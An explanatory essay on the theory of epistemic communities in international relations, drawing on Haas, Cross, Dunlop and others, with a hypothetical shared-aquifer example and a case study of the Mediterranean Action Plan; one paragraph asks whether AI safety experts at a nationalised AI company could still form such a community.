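# Epistemic communities and technical experts in interstate cooperation

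## What an epistemic community is and how it is said to influence states

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem, why it matters and what governments should do about it. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why governments sometimes accept a joint policy that they had earlier ignored or resisted. Their best-known cases are pollution in the Mediterranean, the thinning of the ozone layer and the control of nuclear weapons. They argue that in these cases experts not only gave ministers useful facts but also changed what ministers wanted.

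Lasting cooperation of this sort usually takes the form of an international regime. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, define a regime as a social institution consisting of the principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes that states have agreed on for one issue area, such as trade or whaling. A principle is a broad goal joined to a belief about causes, a norm is a general right or duty, and a rule is specific enough to check, like a timetable for cutting tariffs. An older definition, by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, adds that the parties' expectations converge on these elements. An expert who persuades a minister to sign an agreement has therefore not yet produced a regime, because governments must also expect one another to keep it. Levy and colleagues describe "dead letter" regimes, in which written rules exist but few parties expect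 the others to keep them, and mention the many truces in Bosnia. They count the ozone agreements as a "classic" regime because the rules are explicit, governments appeal to them, and clear violations are the exception.

### The four shared elements

Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, gives the definition that most later writers cite. Members of an epistemic community must be professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. They can come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists, meet formally or live in different countries. The definition also requires them to share four things.

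Suppose, for example, that an aquifer, a body of water-bearing rock, lies beneath four countries, one inland and three on the coast. Hydrologists, geochemists and agricultural economists from all four have studied it for years. They believe that people not yet born have as good a claim on the water as today's farmers. Haas calls values of this kind, which give the experts a reason to act, principled beliefs. The experts also think that heavy pumping near the coast draws seawater into the rock, that the damage would take generations to undo, and that a limit on coastal wells would prevent it. These are causal beliefs, which concern what produces the problem and which measures would reduce it.

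The network also has its own standard of proof. Its members accept a claim about the aquifer only when ten years of readings from monitoring wells and a calibrated computer model both support it, and they give no weight to a ministry's estimate that meets neither condition. Haas calls this shared notions of validity, and he stresses that the members set the criteria themselves. Finally, their common policy enterprise is to work towards a joint system of metered well licences, which they believe will make people better off.

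The definition does not require the experts to be right. Haas holds that a community supplies agreed knowledge, which may or may not be true, and he is interested in its political influence. The hydrologists could be wrong about the seawater and still qualify. They also don't have to agree about everything. Haas expects members to argue intensely when new data arrive and then reach a revised consensus.

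Few researchers have applied the definition strictly. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) counted 638 articles, chapters and books in 54 disciplines that cite Haas's introduction, and found that authors seldom establish whether the people they describe share the four elements. Most use the phrase as a metaphor for any group of experts who advise on policy. The literature on "epistemic communities" therefore supports the theory less than its size suggests.

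### Where the term came from

The idea began in the study of science. In a book published in German in 1935, Ludwik Fleck described the "thought collective", a group with a common style of thinking. Thomas Kuhn's 1962 work on scientific revolutions described communities of researchers who work within one paradigm, a shared set of beliefs and methods. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, credits the sociologist Burkart Holzner with first using the term "epistemic community", in 1968.

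John Ruggie brought the term "epistemic community" into the study of international organisation in 1975. He borrowed the idea of an episteme, a dominant way of looking at social reality, from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, and described an epistemic community as the set of roles that grow up around an episteme. In his account, a shared outlook could come from bureaucratic position as readily as from scientific training. Ernst Haas, who taught Ruggie and was Peter Haas's father, used the concept to understand groups of scientists in world politics.

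Peter Haas narrowed the concept of an epistemic community. Ruggie had used it for a whole worldview, while Haas meant a small number of identifiable people. He also disagreed with his father, Ernst Haas, about how such communities test their claims. Ernst Haas's communities professed belief in tests of reality that outsiders could share, which fit his aim of showing that collective decisions grow more rational over time. Peter Haas doubted such universal standards and required only tests internal to the group. The change is modest but creates a problem, since politicians who cannot apply the tests must take the experts' authority largely on trust.

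### Telling epistemic communities from other groups

Many groups use claims to knowledge to press governments. Haas sorts them in a two-by-two figure by whether their members share causal beliefs and whether there is agreement on the knowledge they draw on.

| | Causal beliefs shared | Causal beliefs not shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge base agreed** | Epistemic communities | Disciplines and professions |
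| **Knowledge base disputed or absent** | Interest groups and social movements | Legislators and government agencies |

In the aquifer case, a growers' association belongs at the bottom left because its members all maintain that pumping does no harm, but on evidence that others contest. The hydrology profession belongs at the top right because hydrologists everywhere use the same equations for groundwater flow but disagree about what is happening in this particular rock. A parliament has neither an agreed body of knowledge nor a shared account of causes.

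An epistemic community should be easiest to distinguish from an interest group when anomalies undermine its causal beliefs. Haas expects its members to withdraw from the policy debate at that point, whereas an interest group would carry on. M. J. Peterson, who studied whaling for the same special issue, distinguishes an epistemic community of cetologists, who study whales, from the managers of the whaling industry, an economic interest group, and from a lobbying coalition of environmentalists. Cross puts the same point in terms of authority, arguing that experts' policy goals must derive from their expertise and that experts lose their authority if officials come to think the goals have some other source. The withdrawal test is hard to use in practice, though, because historians seldom find a community whose central belief collapsed while it was still advising.

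Professions fit the figure less neatly. Haas writes that members of a profession may share causal approaches as well as knowledge but lack common values, which the figure leaves out. He gives the example of economics. Economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians, or the followers of one school of development economics, can be an epistemic community if they pursue projects informed by their shared views. The figure is best read as a rough guide, with the four-part definition deciding doubtful cases.

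According to Haas, government agencies act largely to protect their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community often take jobs in these agencies, and he expects them to keep acting on their shared beliefs. Scholars dispute whether officials who must follow orders can do so.

### From uncertainty to lasting policy

Haas calls the causal logic simple, and it has three steps: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Following the political scientist Alexander George, he considers leaders uncertain when they must choose without adequate information about the situation, or without the general knowledge needed to judge where each option leads. Between states, uncertainty commonly arises because one government's success depends on what others do, and because actions have many consequences that can be only partly estimated. The inland country's agriculture minister, for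 example, knows neither how much her neighbours will pump nor whether salt could ever reach her own wells. Better intelligence about the neighbours' intentions would not answer the question about salt. She also needs an explanation of the physical process, which requires somebody to interpret the well readings.

Leaders do not always notice how little they understand. Haas thinks it often takes a crisis or shock to make them seek advice, and that the experts' own findings can be the shock, as when an alarming report reaches the newspapers. He gives two reasons why such moments favour experts. Leaders cannot easily tell who their allies are or which course will keep them in power, so political calculation offers less guidance than usual. The established procedures that officials normally rely on may also stop working.

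The experts then provide interpretation. They explain causes and the likely results of each option, show how one issue affects another, help a government or a faction within it work out its interests, and help to draft policy. The theory depends mainly on the claim about interests. Suppose the minister learns that her inland wells will turn brackish some twenty years after the coastal ones. She now wants a limit on coastal pumping, which she had regarded as her neighbours' business, though nobody has threatened or paid her. Experts also influence policy by persuading officials that some options cannot work, which shortens the list from which politicians choose.

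Leaders may ask experts for advice to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Haas accepts this, but adds that experts brought in on these terms may still steer policy towards goals the leaders did not have in mind. Dunlop distinguishes more sharply between communities that formed in the research world and offered governments both means and ends, and groups that officials assembled to serve an end already fixed. One of her examples of the second kind is the Delors Committee, which worked out how to deliver Europe's monetary union. The two can look alike because in both an expert report comes before the policy, and only a close study of who picked the experts, and when, can distinguish them.

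Institutionalisation keeps the experts' view in use after governments' initial uncertainty has passed. Members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and write their understanding of the problem into the rules those bodies apply. For example, one of the hydrologists becomes head of the licensing office, and the licence form now requires salinity readings. A later minister inherits both without having heard of the network. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, conclude that such communities' influence persists mainly through the institutions they help to create. Haas finds a reason in research on organisations, which seldom reconsider past choices unless a crisis forces them to. The experts themselves may matter less over time. Cross describes how specialists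 persuaded governments to include services, such as banking and telecommunications, in the world trade talks, and became less influential once governments had accepted the idea.

The view can also spread to other states. Conferences, journals and joint research let a transnational community put the same analysis to several governments at once, and Haas expects its influence to be stronger and more sustained than that of a national one. But a national community can also reach other states if its own government carries its ideas abroad. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that the idea of nuclear arms control spread this way from an American community. The spread of a policy does not by itself show that experts persuaded governments to adopt it. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of research on how policies travel, groups the mechanisms under coercion, competition, learning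 and emulation, and expert persuasion fits best under learning. If the four countries all adopt the same pumping limit within five years, one may have coerced the others, or the smaller ones may have copied a respected neighbour.

### The rival explanations

Other scholars give experts little or no role in explaining cooperation. Realists see world politics as a contest of material power and think a regime reflects how that power is distributed. The best-known version of this view, the theory of hegemonic stability, holds that regimes depend on a dominant state to set them up and sustain them. In the aquifer case, the theory would predict that the strongest country proposes the limit, the terms suit its own farmers, the others give way to threats or payments, and the arrangement decays as that country weakens. Levy and colleagues reported little support for this theory in the case studies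 available by 1995. The trade regime built around the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, survived the relative decline of American economic dominance after the 1970s. Levy and colleagues still thought other power-based explanations worth testing, such as the idea that regimes form more easily among states of roughly equal strength.

A different account assumes that governments already know their interests and act on them. They struggle to secure a deal that all of them would prefer to no deal. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, distinguishes two situations. In a collaboration problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by cheating while the others comply. In a coordination problem, such as settling on a common technical standard, nobody gains by departing from the agreement once it is in place. This account would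 predict meters, inspections and penalties on the aquifer, because every country would like to pump more while its neighbours pump less. A government would change its position when its costs changed, for example because desalination had become cheap. Hydrologists would supply numbers for the bargaining but would not change the governments' aims.

A third explanation is domestic pressure. In Robert Putnam's two-level game, from 1988, each government bargains at home and abroad at the same time, so it can sign only what its supporters will accept. If this explanation is right, national positions should follow the strength of growers, water companies and voters, and should shift after an election or a change of coalition. A country with a powerful farm lobby would hold out against an agreement regardless of what its hydrologists reported.

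If the epistemic account is right, governments should change their stated aims after contact with the experts, and move toward the experts' beliefs, even where power, costs and lobbies stayed much the same. The change would come sooner and go further in countries where members of the network held office. The policy would also reflect the experts' own advice. For example, it would strictly limit coastal wells, which only their model recommends, instead of imposing the equal cut for everyone that bargaining might produce. Haas describes the research needed to test this as straightforward but painstaking. Researchers identify the network's members, reconstruct their beliefs from early publications and testimony, and then follow the decision step by step through documents and interviews, a method called process tracing. They also ask which plausible outcomes the experts' involvement ruled out,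 and compare countries where the network was active with countries where it was not, before, during and after its period of activity.

These explanations can be true together, which makes them harder to test. Haas presents his approach as a partial supplement to theories of power. In his own special issue, John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economic settlement after the Second World War found that experts could agree only in areas removed from intense political activity. From this and earlier work, Haas concluded that the distribution of power still strongly conditions how far states follow expert networks. Scholars still dispute how much influence that leaves for experts. In 1995 Levy and colleagues thought that arguments about expert communities needed considerable further development before anyone could properly test them as explanations of how regimes form.

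AI safety experts study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and they work in universities, non-profit groups, government institutes and the companies that build the most capable models. The same tests apply to them, namely whether they share the four elements and whether they could change what rival governments want from an agreement on AI. If a state nationalised one of those companies, by taking ownership or direct control of it, the company's safety staff would work for the state or under its orders. They would keep their expertise, but the government could decide whom they spoke to, what they published and what position they defended abroad. It is uncertain whether they could still act as members of an epistemic community.

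## Theoretical arguments about experts who work for the state

In Haas's theory, government employees can belong to an epistemic community, and some members need to take government jobs. Governments had often responded differently to the same expert consensus, which suggested to him that consensus alone could not explain their actions. He thought it also mattered whether the experts could gain and use bureaucratic power, for example through seats on advisory and regulatory bodies.

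By then, governments had hired many experts. The United States federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983, when scientists, engineers and computer specialists made up 15 per cent of its white-collar workforce, compared with 6 per cent of the workforce elsewhere. Haas thinks this hiring weakened politicians' central control over their departments. But he also reports that studies of American science policy found only slight and passing influence by scientists, and that many foreign ministries resisted encroachment by technical ministries. A country can therefore employ hundreds of hydrologists without having any of them present when the minister decides about the shared aquifer in the earlier example.

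### Beliefs against career pressure

Suppose a minister in one of the coastal countries wants to exempt the largest farms from the pumping limit before an election. The hydrologist who heads the licensing office hears that her promotion depends on a report supporting the exemption. A rational-choice theorist would expect her to write it to get the promotion. Haas expects her to refuse if she belongs to an epistemic community, because the values and causal beliefs she shares with its members should offset or outweigh her career interests and the minister's known wishes.

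Haas gives several reasons why members of an epistemic community tend to keep their shared views. They dislike invoking policies that rest on explanations they reject. Colleagues elsewhere give them information to compare with their own and moral support when their views are unpopular. These ties also make it harder to recant. Haas draws on the sociologist Joseph Ben-David, who saw scientific communities as an extreme case of effective social control with very few sanctions.

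Earlier in the same article, Haas concedes that a common faith in scientific method does not keep scientists in a bureaucracy united or protect them from institutional pressure or political temptation. He adds that politics has tended to settle the issue where the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions.

Both claims can be true because they concern different people. The concession is about scientists in general, who share a method. The claim about careers is about members of an epistemic community, who also share values, an account of causes and a policy aim, and whose colleagues would notice if they changed their advice. The hydrologist feels the pressure in either case, but she is more likely to withstand it if her field agrees about the seawater and she still meets the hydrologists from the other three countries than if the evidence is in dispute and her only professional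 contacts are at the ministry. Her employer can't control what her field believes, but it has considerable influence over whom she meets.

This argument risks being circular, since anyone who gives way could be dismissed as never having been a member. A fair test has to identify the members from what they published before the pressure began, and Haas's evidence doesn't do this. He mentions C. Everett Koop, the American Surgeon General, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds, and company scientists who kept to their findings about the atmosphere against their employer's immediate interests. Haas picked these people because they held out, so they show that resistance is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is. His contrary examples are Nazi medical science and Trofim Lysenko's evolutionary studies in the Soviet Union,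 which he treats as pathological cases that social pressure eventually ended. He believes more generally that political influence on expert advice can wear off over the medium to long term, but that is little help to governments negotiating while their experts are still under pressure.

### Bargaining and access

In a commentary for the 1992 special issue, James Sebenius applied negotiation analysis, the study of how parties reach deals, to the same experts. As Dunlop summarises him, an epistemic community starts with a "natural coalition" of people who share its beliefs. It gains influence by bargaining with others until it has a "winning coalition", one strong enough to carry the policy. The hydrologists might recruit the coastal towns whose drinking water is turning salty and offer the finance ministry the licence fees. Both partners can join without believing the computer model, as long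 as they prefer the deal to what they have now.

Haas thinks a government post gives experts a chance to advise a minister, whose goals may then change. In Sebenius's argument, the post is also a bargaining asset, because an expert who heads a licensing office, for example, can withhold a permit or write the first draft of an agreement. In both cases, policy follows the experts' advice soon after they take office, so a researcher cannot distinguish persuasion from bargaining by comparing dates alone. The minister's papers might help, since a minister who was persuaded should defend the policy as her own aim, while one who was outbargained should call it a concession and try to drop it once the coalition behind it weakens.

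Haas could accept much of this, since he lists coalition-building as one of the things experts do for a policy. The remaining disagreement is whether experts change other people's aims or only combine existing ones. Dunlop takes a middle position. She thinks agreed knowledge may have its full effect only with help from politically shrewder groups, but she objects when researchers fold epistemic communities into theories of interest coalitions and then stop studying the experts. She also asks what happens to the experts' own beliefs as their alliances become stable, an open question that bears on officials.

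David Toke criticized the theory on different grounds in a 1999 article on environmental groups. According to Cross, both he and Ronald Krebs thought that scholars had overstated the influence of epistemic communities by taking their access to decision-makers for granted. Other groups compete for decision-makers' attention and may be more convincing. Toke added that governments arguably know more than outside experts about managing a crisis.

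Dunlop replied in the same journal a year later. According to Cross, she argued that experts inevitably become politically active and called for more research on how communities compete with one another and with other groups. Toke and Dunlop also disagreed about whether Haas treats experts as morally superior to other participants. In a later chapter, Dunlop argues that he does not. On her reading, Haas claims only that experts deal mainly with decision-makers and are distinct from interest groups with unselfish aims.

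In her reply, she also criticised Haas for leaving unclear which of the four shared elements best explains what a community wants. This matters for officials. Suppose the hydrologist still believes that coastal pumping draws in seawater, but under orders she stops working for metered licences. She has left the community if membership depends on the common policy aim, but she is still a member, though a silent one, if it depends on causal beliefs and tests of validity. In a later chapter, Dunlop reads Haas as treating those two elements as the essential ones, so he would probably still count her as a member.

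### How governments choose and control their experts

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. The principal-agent problem arises because the agent usually knows more and may want something else. For example, a minister cannot check a groundwater model herself, and a hydrologist who favours certain licences could slant it towards them. A principal can respond by choosing agents who already share her aims, monitoring their work, or rewarding the results she wants. Haas presents his theory of epistemic communities as an alternative to principal-agent thinking. Dunlop applies principal-agent analysis within Haas's theory to study how governments use epistemic communities to deliver choices they have already made.

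She distinguishes experts who shape both means and ends from experts who serve an end already fixed. There are two other possible situations, in which the government keeps control of both means and ends, or sets the experts' research agenda but adopts an objective they proposed. She argues that decision-makers learn differently in each of the four situations. A hydrologist whom the minister hired to make a 20 per cent cut workable has less room to influence policy than one whom the minister asked whether any cut was necessary. Haas's account of experts who change what a state wants applies mainly to the second hydrologist.

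Dunlop describes experts as unusual agents because they have no direct financial stake in the policy and take part by choice. She compares them to long-term shareholders in the knowledge they created, who may compete with rivals for control of the field. This description fits a professor on an advisory panel better than a career official, whose salary and pension depend on the government. A government should therefore find experts easier to control once it employs them. It also has a reason to employ them, since the economist Oliver Williamson argued that organisations facing uncertainty tend to produce their own information instead of buying it.

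Governments also lose something by controlling their experts. Dunlop writes that governments use experts to deliver a chosen policy credibly as well as efficiently. If everyone knows that a hydrologist writes what the minister wants, the report persuades nobody, and the minister loses one of the benefits of hiring an expert. Governments therefore have some reason to let their experts work independently.

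The relationship between officials and experts can also change over time. Dunlop studied European Commission officials and the experts who advised them on growth-promoting hormones for livestock. She found that the officials' calculation explained how the relationship began, and that socialisation, in which people absorb one another's outlook, explained more of it later. So a government may choose experts for its own purposes and later come to share some of theirs. This is one case, and the Commission is not a national ministry. In the same field, American and European experts interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and the two sides used these interpretations to justify different policies.

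Dunlop also cites a survey by Mitchell and colleagues of nuclear scientists in the United States and European Union member states. It found that left-right political values and national context both mattered for the scientists' policy preferences. This gives some support to Krebs's earlier suspicion that members of epistemic communities simply reflect their own countries' cultures and strategic interests, though scientists from different countries could prefer different policies and still broadly agree about the physics.

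### Cohesion in place of independence

Cross doubts that the employer matters much, and quotes William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, who studied trade in services: "the issue is not where community members sit but instead what they say". She argues that epistemic communities often sit inside government, where they can still act independently and can reach decision-makers more easily than outsiders can. This is her answer to Toke and Krebs on access. She also thinks it makes little difference whether the experts found one another, responded to a campaign group or met because a minister put them on a committee. In her view, a committee's members can turn it into an epistemic community.

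What decides influence, on her hypothesis, is internal cohesion. She measures it in four ways:

- how competitive the selection of members is, and how rigorous their training
- how often they meet and in what setting, with informal meetings in small groups counting for most
- their professional norms, including the procedures by which they reach agreement
- their common culture, meaning a sense of purpose and identity that they recognise in one another

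Each of these is a matter of degree, and Cross does not require all of them to be strong. She argues that a close-knit group can disagree about substance and still reach a common position, because its members trust the way they settle disagreements. She gives more weight to professional bonds than to scientific method, so judges, diplomats and generals can form epistemic communities. Her examples include European ambassadors and officers who work under instructions from their capitals.

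To distinguish an epistemic community from an ordinary committee, Cross would interview its members and the people who deal with them. She would ask whether the members trained together or knew each other before, whether they meet outside work, and whether their norms are independent of their official function. She would also ask whether the committee produces more than its formal role requires. This last question comes close to asking whether the group is influential, so a researcher who uses it to identify epistemic communities and then reports that they have influence has partly assumed the result. Researchers need to measure cohesion separately from influence, preferably before the decision is made.

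Adler's study of arms control raises a different difficulty. He found that the American community was several factions that shared enough common ground to oppose the same intellectual and policy rivals. If so loose a group could influence policy, strong cohesion is not necessary, though it may still help. Cross could correctly answer that she claims only that cohesion affects the degree of influence, but this makes her hypothesis harder to refute.

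Near the end of her argument, Cross cites a 2004 article in which Haas holds that expertise is most powerful when people see the experts as honest and free from political interference. She concludes that a consensus among high-status experts who are seen this way is often quite powerful. So for Cross, experts can work for the state, but it still helps if their audience believes that the state does not dictate their opinions. The minister who hired the hydrologist may know her well enough to believe this, but a neighbouring government has less reason to, and may treat everything she says about salinity as an opening position in a negotiation.

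The employer also has some power over cohesion. A ministry decides whether its hydrologist may travel, whom she may write to and whether she can attend the informal meetings that Cross values most. A cohesive group might not stay cohesive under a government that dislikes its advice.

Cross adds one reason to think that official posts help. Haas expects leaders to look for new ideas mainly after a crisis, whereas Cross regards uncertainty as almost constant in world politics and expects experts to be at work all the time. Experts may need to establish themselves before a crisis to have a voice when it comes, as someone who already runs a licensing office has done.

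Faculti's *epistemic communities of practice* (2023) reports that Adler now thinks the original research was incomplete because it neglected practice. He and Vincent Pouliot define practices as patterned, meaningful actions that knowledgeable people perform in an organisation. Applied to officials, this idea suggests that a hydrologist's daily routines might tie her to her ministry more closely than her beliefs tie her to hydrologists abroad. Cross opposes merging epistemic communities with communities of practice, because people who share a practice may have no common policy goal and may not even know that they belong to a group.

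### How ideas are selected, spread and kept

In *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, Adler and Haas describe international politics as an evolutionary process. Experts supply new policy ideas, carry them between countries and help with the political process in which governments select some of them. Institutions then preserve the selected ideas. Even an excellent idea has no international effect unless states use their power to support it.

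A government post should help experts more with the selection and preservation of policies than at other stages, because it puts them close to the politicians who select policies and the agencies that preserve them. Its effect on invention is less clear. Haas cites James Wilson's finding that large institutions are more likely than small ones to generate new ideas but less likely to adopt them. A state can also spread its experts' views abroad more forcefully than a conference can, but it can prevent those experts from attending conferences.

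According to Adler and Haas, experts' work includes showing policymakers how officials in other countries reason, which makes each government's behaviour easier for the others to predict. Officials who talk regularly to their foreign counterparts are well placed to do this. Haas notes, however, that researchers who had studied informal alliances between officials of different governments could not show that the alliances independently influenced outcomes, and that the links weakened as an issue became politically prominent. He complains that these researchers never asked whether the officials' interests came from their posts or from beliefs they had brought with them and would keep after leaving. The sociologist Diana Crane studied international scientific groups and found that shared causal beliefs mattered more to outcomes than the channels through which the experts worked.

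Taking office may also change what the experts believe. Adler and Haas, quoted by Dunlop, say that a community may add ideas to its core beliefs as its bureaucratic influence grows. After some years in an agriculture ministry, the hydrologists might begin to count food supply among their aims, either because they learned something or because the ministry captured them. Timing would help to tell which, since the change should follow new data if they learned, and a new minister or employer if they were captured.

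### Three predictions

The arguments about access imply that a government post raises experts' influence. If so, after a member of an epistemic community takes office, the government's aims should move towards positions the community had already published. The prediction would fail if comparable countries without such officials moved as early and as far. Evidence that ministers had usually settled on the policy before they appointed the experts, as with the Delors Committee, would also count against the claim, because in such cases the policy would explain the appointment.

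A further prediction is that binding instructions remove experts' influence. An instructed delegate must speak and vote as her government directs, so foreign counterparts learn what her government wants but cannot be sure what she thinks. She also cannot give way when another country's expert has better evidence. But instructions do not limit what she advises at home, where she may even have drafted them, so the prediction is more likely to hold for her influence on other governments than on her own. It would count against the prediction if instructed delegates repeatedly reached the experts' view together and then persuaded their governments to rewrite the instructions, as Cross would expect cohesive groups to do. It would also count against it if bodies of instructed delegates adopted expert recommendations as often, on equally contentious issues, as bodies whose members attend as experts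 rather than as government representatives.

The last prediction is that secrecy splits a transnational community into national ones, because it restricts the conferences, joint research and informal contact that hold the community together. Experts who can no longer see one another's data should gradually rely on different evidence, then accept different standards of proof, and finally recommend what suits their own governments. A post that gives a hydrologist influence at home may also require her silence, which could weaken the network abroad. The prediction would be wrong if experts in rival states, cut off from one another for years, still gave the same account of causes, applied the same tests and recommended the same policy. It would also be much weaker if communities that published and met freely split along national lines just as often. American and European experts on livestock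 hormones divided over the same evidence, so before attributing a split to secrecy, a researcher would have to compare secret fields with open ones and check that the split came after the secrecy.

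## The Mediterranean Action Plan: interviews and a comparison of countries

In the early 1970s tar washed up on Mediterranean beaches and many coastal cities emptied untreated sewage into the sea. Governments knew little about how much pollution there was or where most of it came from. In 1975 the coastal states and the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, a joint programme of research, planning and law. The *Action Plan For The Protection Of The Marine Environment*, which opened the programme's second phase in 1995, lists among the original objectives helping governments to assess and control marine pollution and to write their own environmental policies. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), founded in 1972, ran the plan and later used it as the model for plans in ten other regional seas.

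Haas's *Do regimes matter?* (1989) and a book he published the following year made the plan one of the best-known cases of an epistemic community. He interviewed more than ninety people and read United Nations archives. The papers he cites include a UN adviser's report on a 1972 visit to Algeria and Tunisia and a consultant's description of harbours as "evil smelling places" where gas and oil sometimes bubbled to the surface. He then compared how far eighteen coastal states had complied with the plan.

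Haas wanted to explain why governments that had opposed joint pollution control came to support it. In 1972 the Algerian president, Houari Boumediene, said he was against improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians. Many officials in poorer countries also objected to negotiating with Northern countries they regarded as exploitative. Haas thinks these objections were far stronger than any shared dislike of a dirty sea, so a shared interest in clean water cannot explain the agreement.

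The states signed the Barcelona Convention in 1976. It commits them in general terms to preventing and reducing pollution, and leaves the details to protocols, which are subsidiary treaties on specific subjects. Two protocols accompanied it, one on dumping waste from ships and aircraft and one on cooperation after oil spills. A protocol on pollution from land followed in 1980, and one on protected areas in 1982. The 1980 protocol was the most important, because most of the pollution comes from land. It was also the hardest to accept, because controlling this pollution requires a state to regulate its own factories, farms and sewers.

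### How UNEP built the network

When the plan began, the region had hardly any marine science, especially on the southern shore. UNEP and other UN agencies responded with a research and monitoring programme called MED POL, which started with seven pilot projects in research centres that the governments had chosen. UNEP supplied equipment, research money and training. Frantzi reports in *Theoretical perspectives on international environmental regime effectiveness* that UNEP gave most of these resources to the countries that needed them most.

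The laboratories had measured pollution in such different ways that their results were hard to compare, so MED POL also introduced common methods. Chemists in Alexandria and Barcelona could then check each other's readings. In Haas's terms, they were acquiring shared notions of validity.

UNEP also invited scientists to meetings as individuals. Many worked for state universities or government laboratories, but they spoke as experts and did not have to defend a national position. A scientist could therefore describe a polluted bay that her foreign ministry would have preferred not to mention. She also took her colleagues' findings home.

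Haas identifies the epistemic community with a group of ecologists who shared specific beliefs about how pollution works, as well as a faith in scientific method. They wanted rules that covered many pollutants and many routes into the sea. The convention is consistent with this outlook, since it defines pollution as the harmful introduction "directly or indirectly" of "substances or energy", which includes warm water from a power station as well as oil. Haas notes that other disciplines define pollution more narrowly. But the convention's wording closely follows a definition that a United Nations group of marine scientists had written several years earlier, so it shows the influence of experts in general more clearly than the influence of the Mediterranean ecologists.

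The treaty could have been written differently. In 1974 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, whose main concern at sea was fisheries, prepared a first draft. Later that year the governments turned instead to UNEP, which drew up a more comprehensive plan with the help of forty Mediterranean marine experts. Governments had at first concentrated on oil from ships because it was the most visible pollutant, but the scientific meetings drew attention to other pollutants and to sources on land.

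### Where the experts held office

Haas found that compliance was strongest in countries where members of the network worked in ministries with the power to regulate polluters. In his account, governments first joined a weak regime for various reasons, and the regime then strengthened the experts with money, data and contacts. Once they had posts at home, they pressed for stricter national controls and broader international rules. Haas therefore answers the question in his title by arguing that a regime can change what its members want, as well as record what they have already agreed.

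Haas describes the change as learning, and borrows a distinction from research on organisations. In single-loop learning, an organisation finds a better way to reach an aim it does not question. In double-loop learning, it adopts a new aim and new means of achieving it. A ministry that installs better oil booms to protect its ports is engaged in single-loop learning, while one that begins to treat the health of the sea as a goal of industrial policy is engaged in double-loop learning. Haas's claim that experts changed governments' interests depends on the second kind.

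He looked for evidence of compliance in what governments did at home. His sources include figures on French environmental spending, records of industrial discharges around the Étang de Berre near Marseille, and a study of how Israel introduced environmental impact assessment, the practice of examining a project's likely damage before approving it. These are better evidence of compliance than treaty signatures, but they differ by country and are hard to compare on a single scale.

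Algeria changed its position the most. It did not sign the convention in 1976, but it joined in 1981 and passed a general environmental law in 1983. Meanwhile, pollution had become a local concern. Zinc killed shellfish at Ghazaouet in 1975, waste from paper production killed fish at Mostaganem in 1976, and discharges from fertiliser and petrochemical plants killed fish at other ports. Scientists supported by the plan could link the dead fish to particular industries. Ali Bakalem, for example, presented a preliminary study of industrial pollution on the western Algerian coast at a workshop that UNEP co-sponsored in Cagliari in 1980. The government now had evidence about its own coast from people working in Algeria, which would have been harder to dismiss as a northern complaint.

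Egypt had more to lose from strict controls. Its industry grew by 10.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 1984, the fastest rate in the region, compared with 1.4 per cent in France. It still signed the convention at the start, and in 1982 it set up an environmental agency and passed a law to protect the Nile and its waterways from pollution. This fits Haas's argument that scientists strengthened by the UN programme could get a government whose priority was growth to listen to them. But some of his Egyptian data came from officials of the American aid agency whom he interviewed in Alexandria in January 1983, and American aid was helping to pay for the city's new sewers. The scientists may have persuaded the government that sewers were necessary, but the aid also made it much easier for the government to agree.

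Italy had plenty of scientists and industry but no environment ministry until 1986. Before then, departments with other main duties, such as public works or merchant shipping, shared responsibility for the sea and rivers. Haas's argument implies that such a country should comply less fully than its scientific strength would suggest, because its experts have no regulatory post from which to act. Italy passed a law limiting discharges into water in 1976, the year of the convention, but repeatedly postponed the deadlines for polluters. The law alone would make Italy look like an early success, so researchers have to examine what regulators enforced.

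The comparison of countries is stronger evidence than the history of the negotiations, because all the countries had the same treaty and heard much the same science. If the treaty alone had been enough to change policy, they should have responded more uniformly. Haas also examined attitude surveys and the growth of environmental groups to see whether public opinion could explain the differences. A 1979 study found only four small environmental groups in Israel, which still introduced impact assessment. This counts against the simple explanation that organised campaigners forced governments to act, although residents and fishermen can put pressure on a government without forming a group.

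Haas also mentions acid rain, where ecologists lacked access to decision-makers in the United States. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, proposed a two-country treaty in 1983, and the White House ignored him. This qualifies the argument about office, because Ruckelshaus ran a regulatory agency but foreign agreements depended on people who did not share his view.

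### France's control over its scientists

France had the largest economy on the Mediterranean, experienced marine scientists and an environment ministry dating from 1971. But the French foreign ministry closely controlled the scientists. French delegates to the negotiations acted on instructions and telephoned Paris for permission to compromise, so other negotiators could persuade a French delegate without securing the agreement of officials in Paris.

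The French government also controlled some of the research. Drawing on Haas's book, Kütting (2000) reports in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* that by 1976 the participants in MED POL had agreed on thirteen projects, but they completed only two. The unfinished projects included studies of sediments, airborne pollution, the chemistry of pollutants in the open sea, and how to model the sea. According to Haas, France blocked the funding because the results might have weakened its position in the talks on land-based pollution, which concerned which pollutants to cover and how they reached the sea. France provided much of the programme's money, so it could influence what scientists in other countries found out as well as what its own scientists said.

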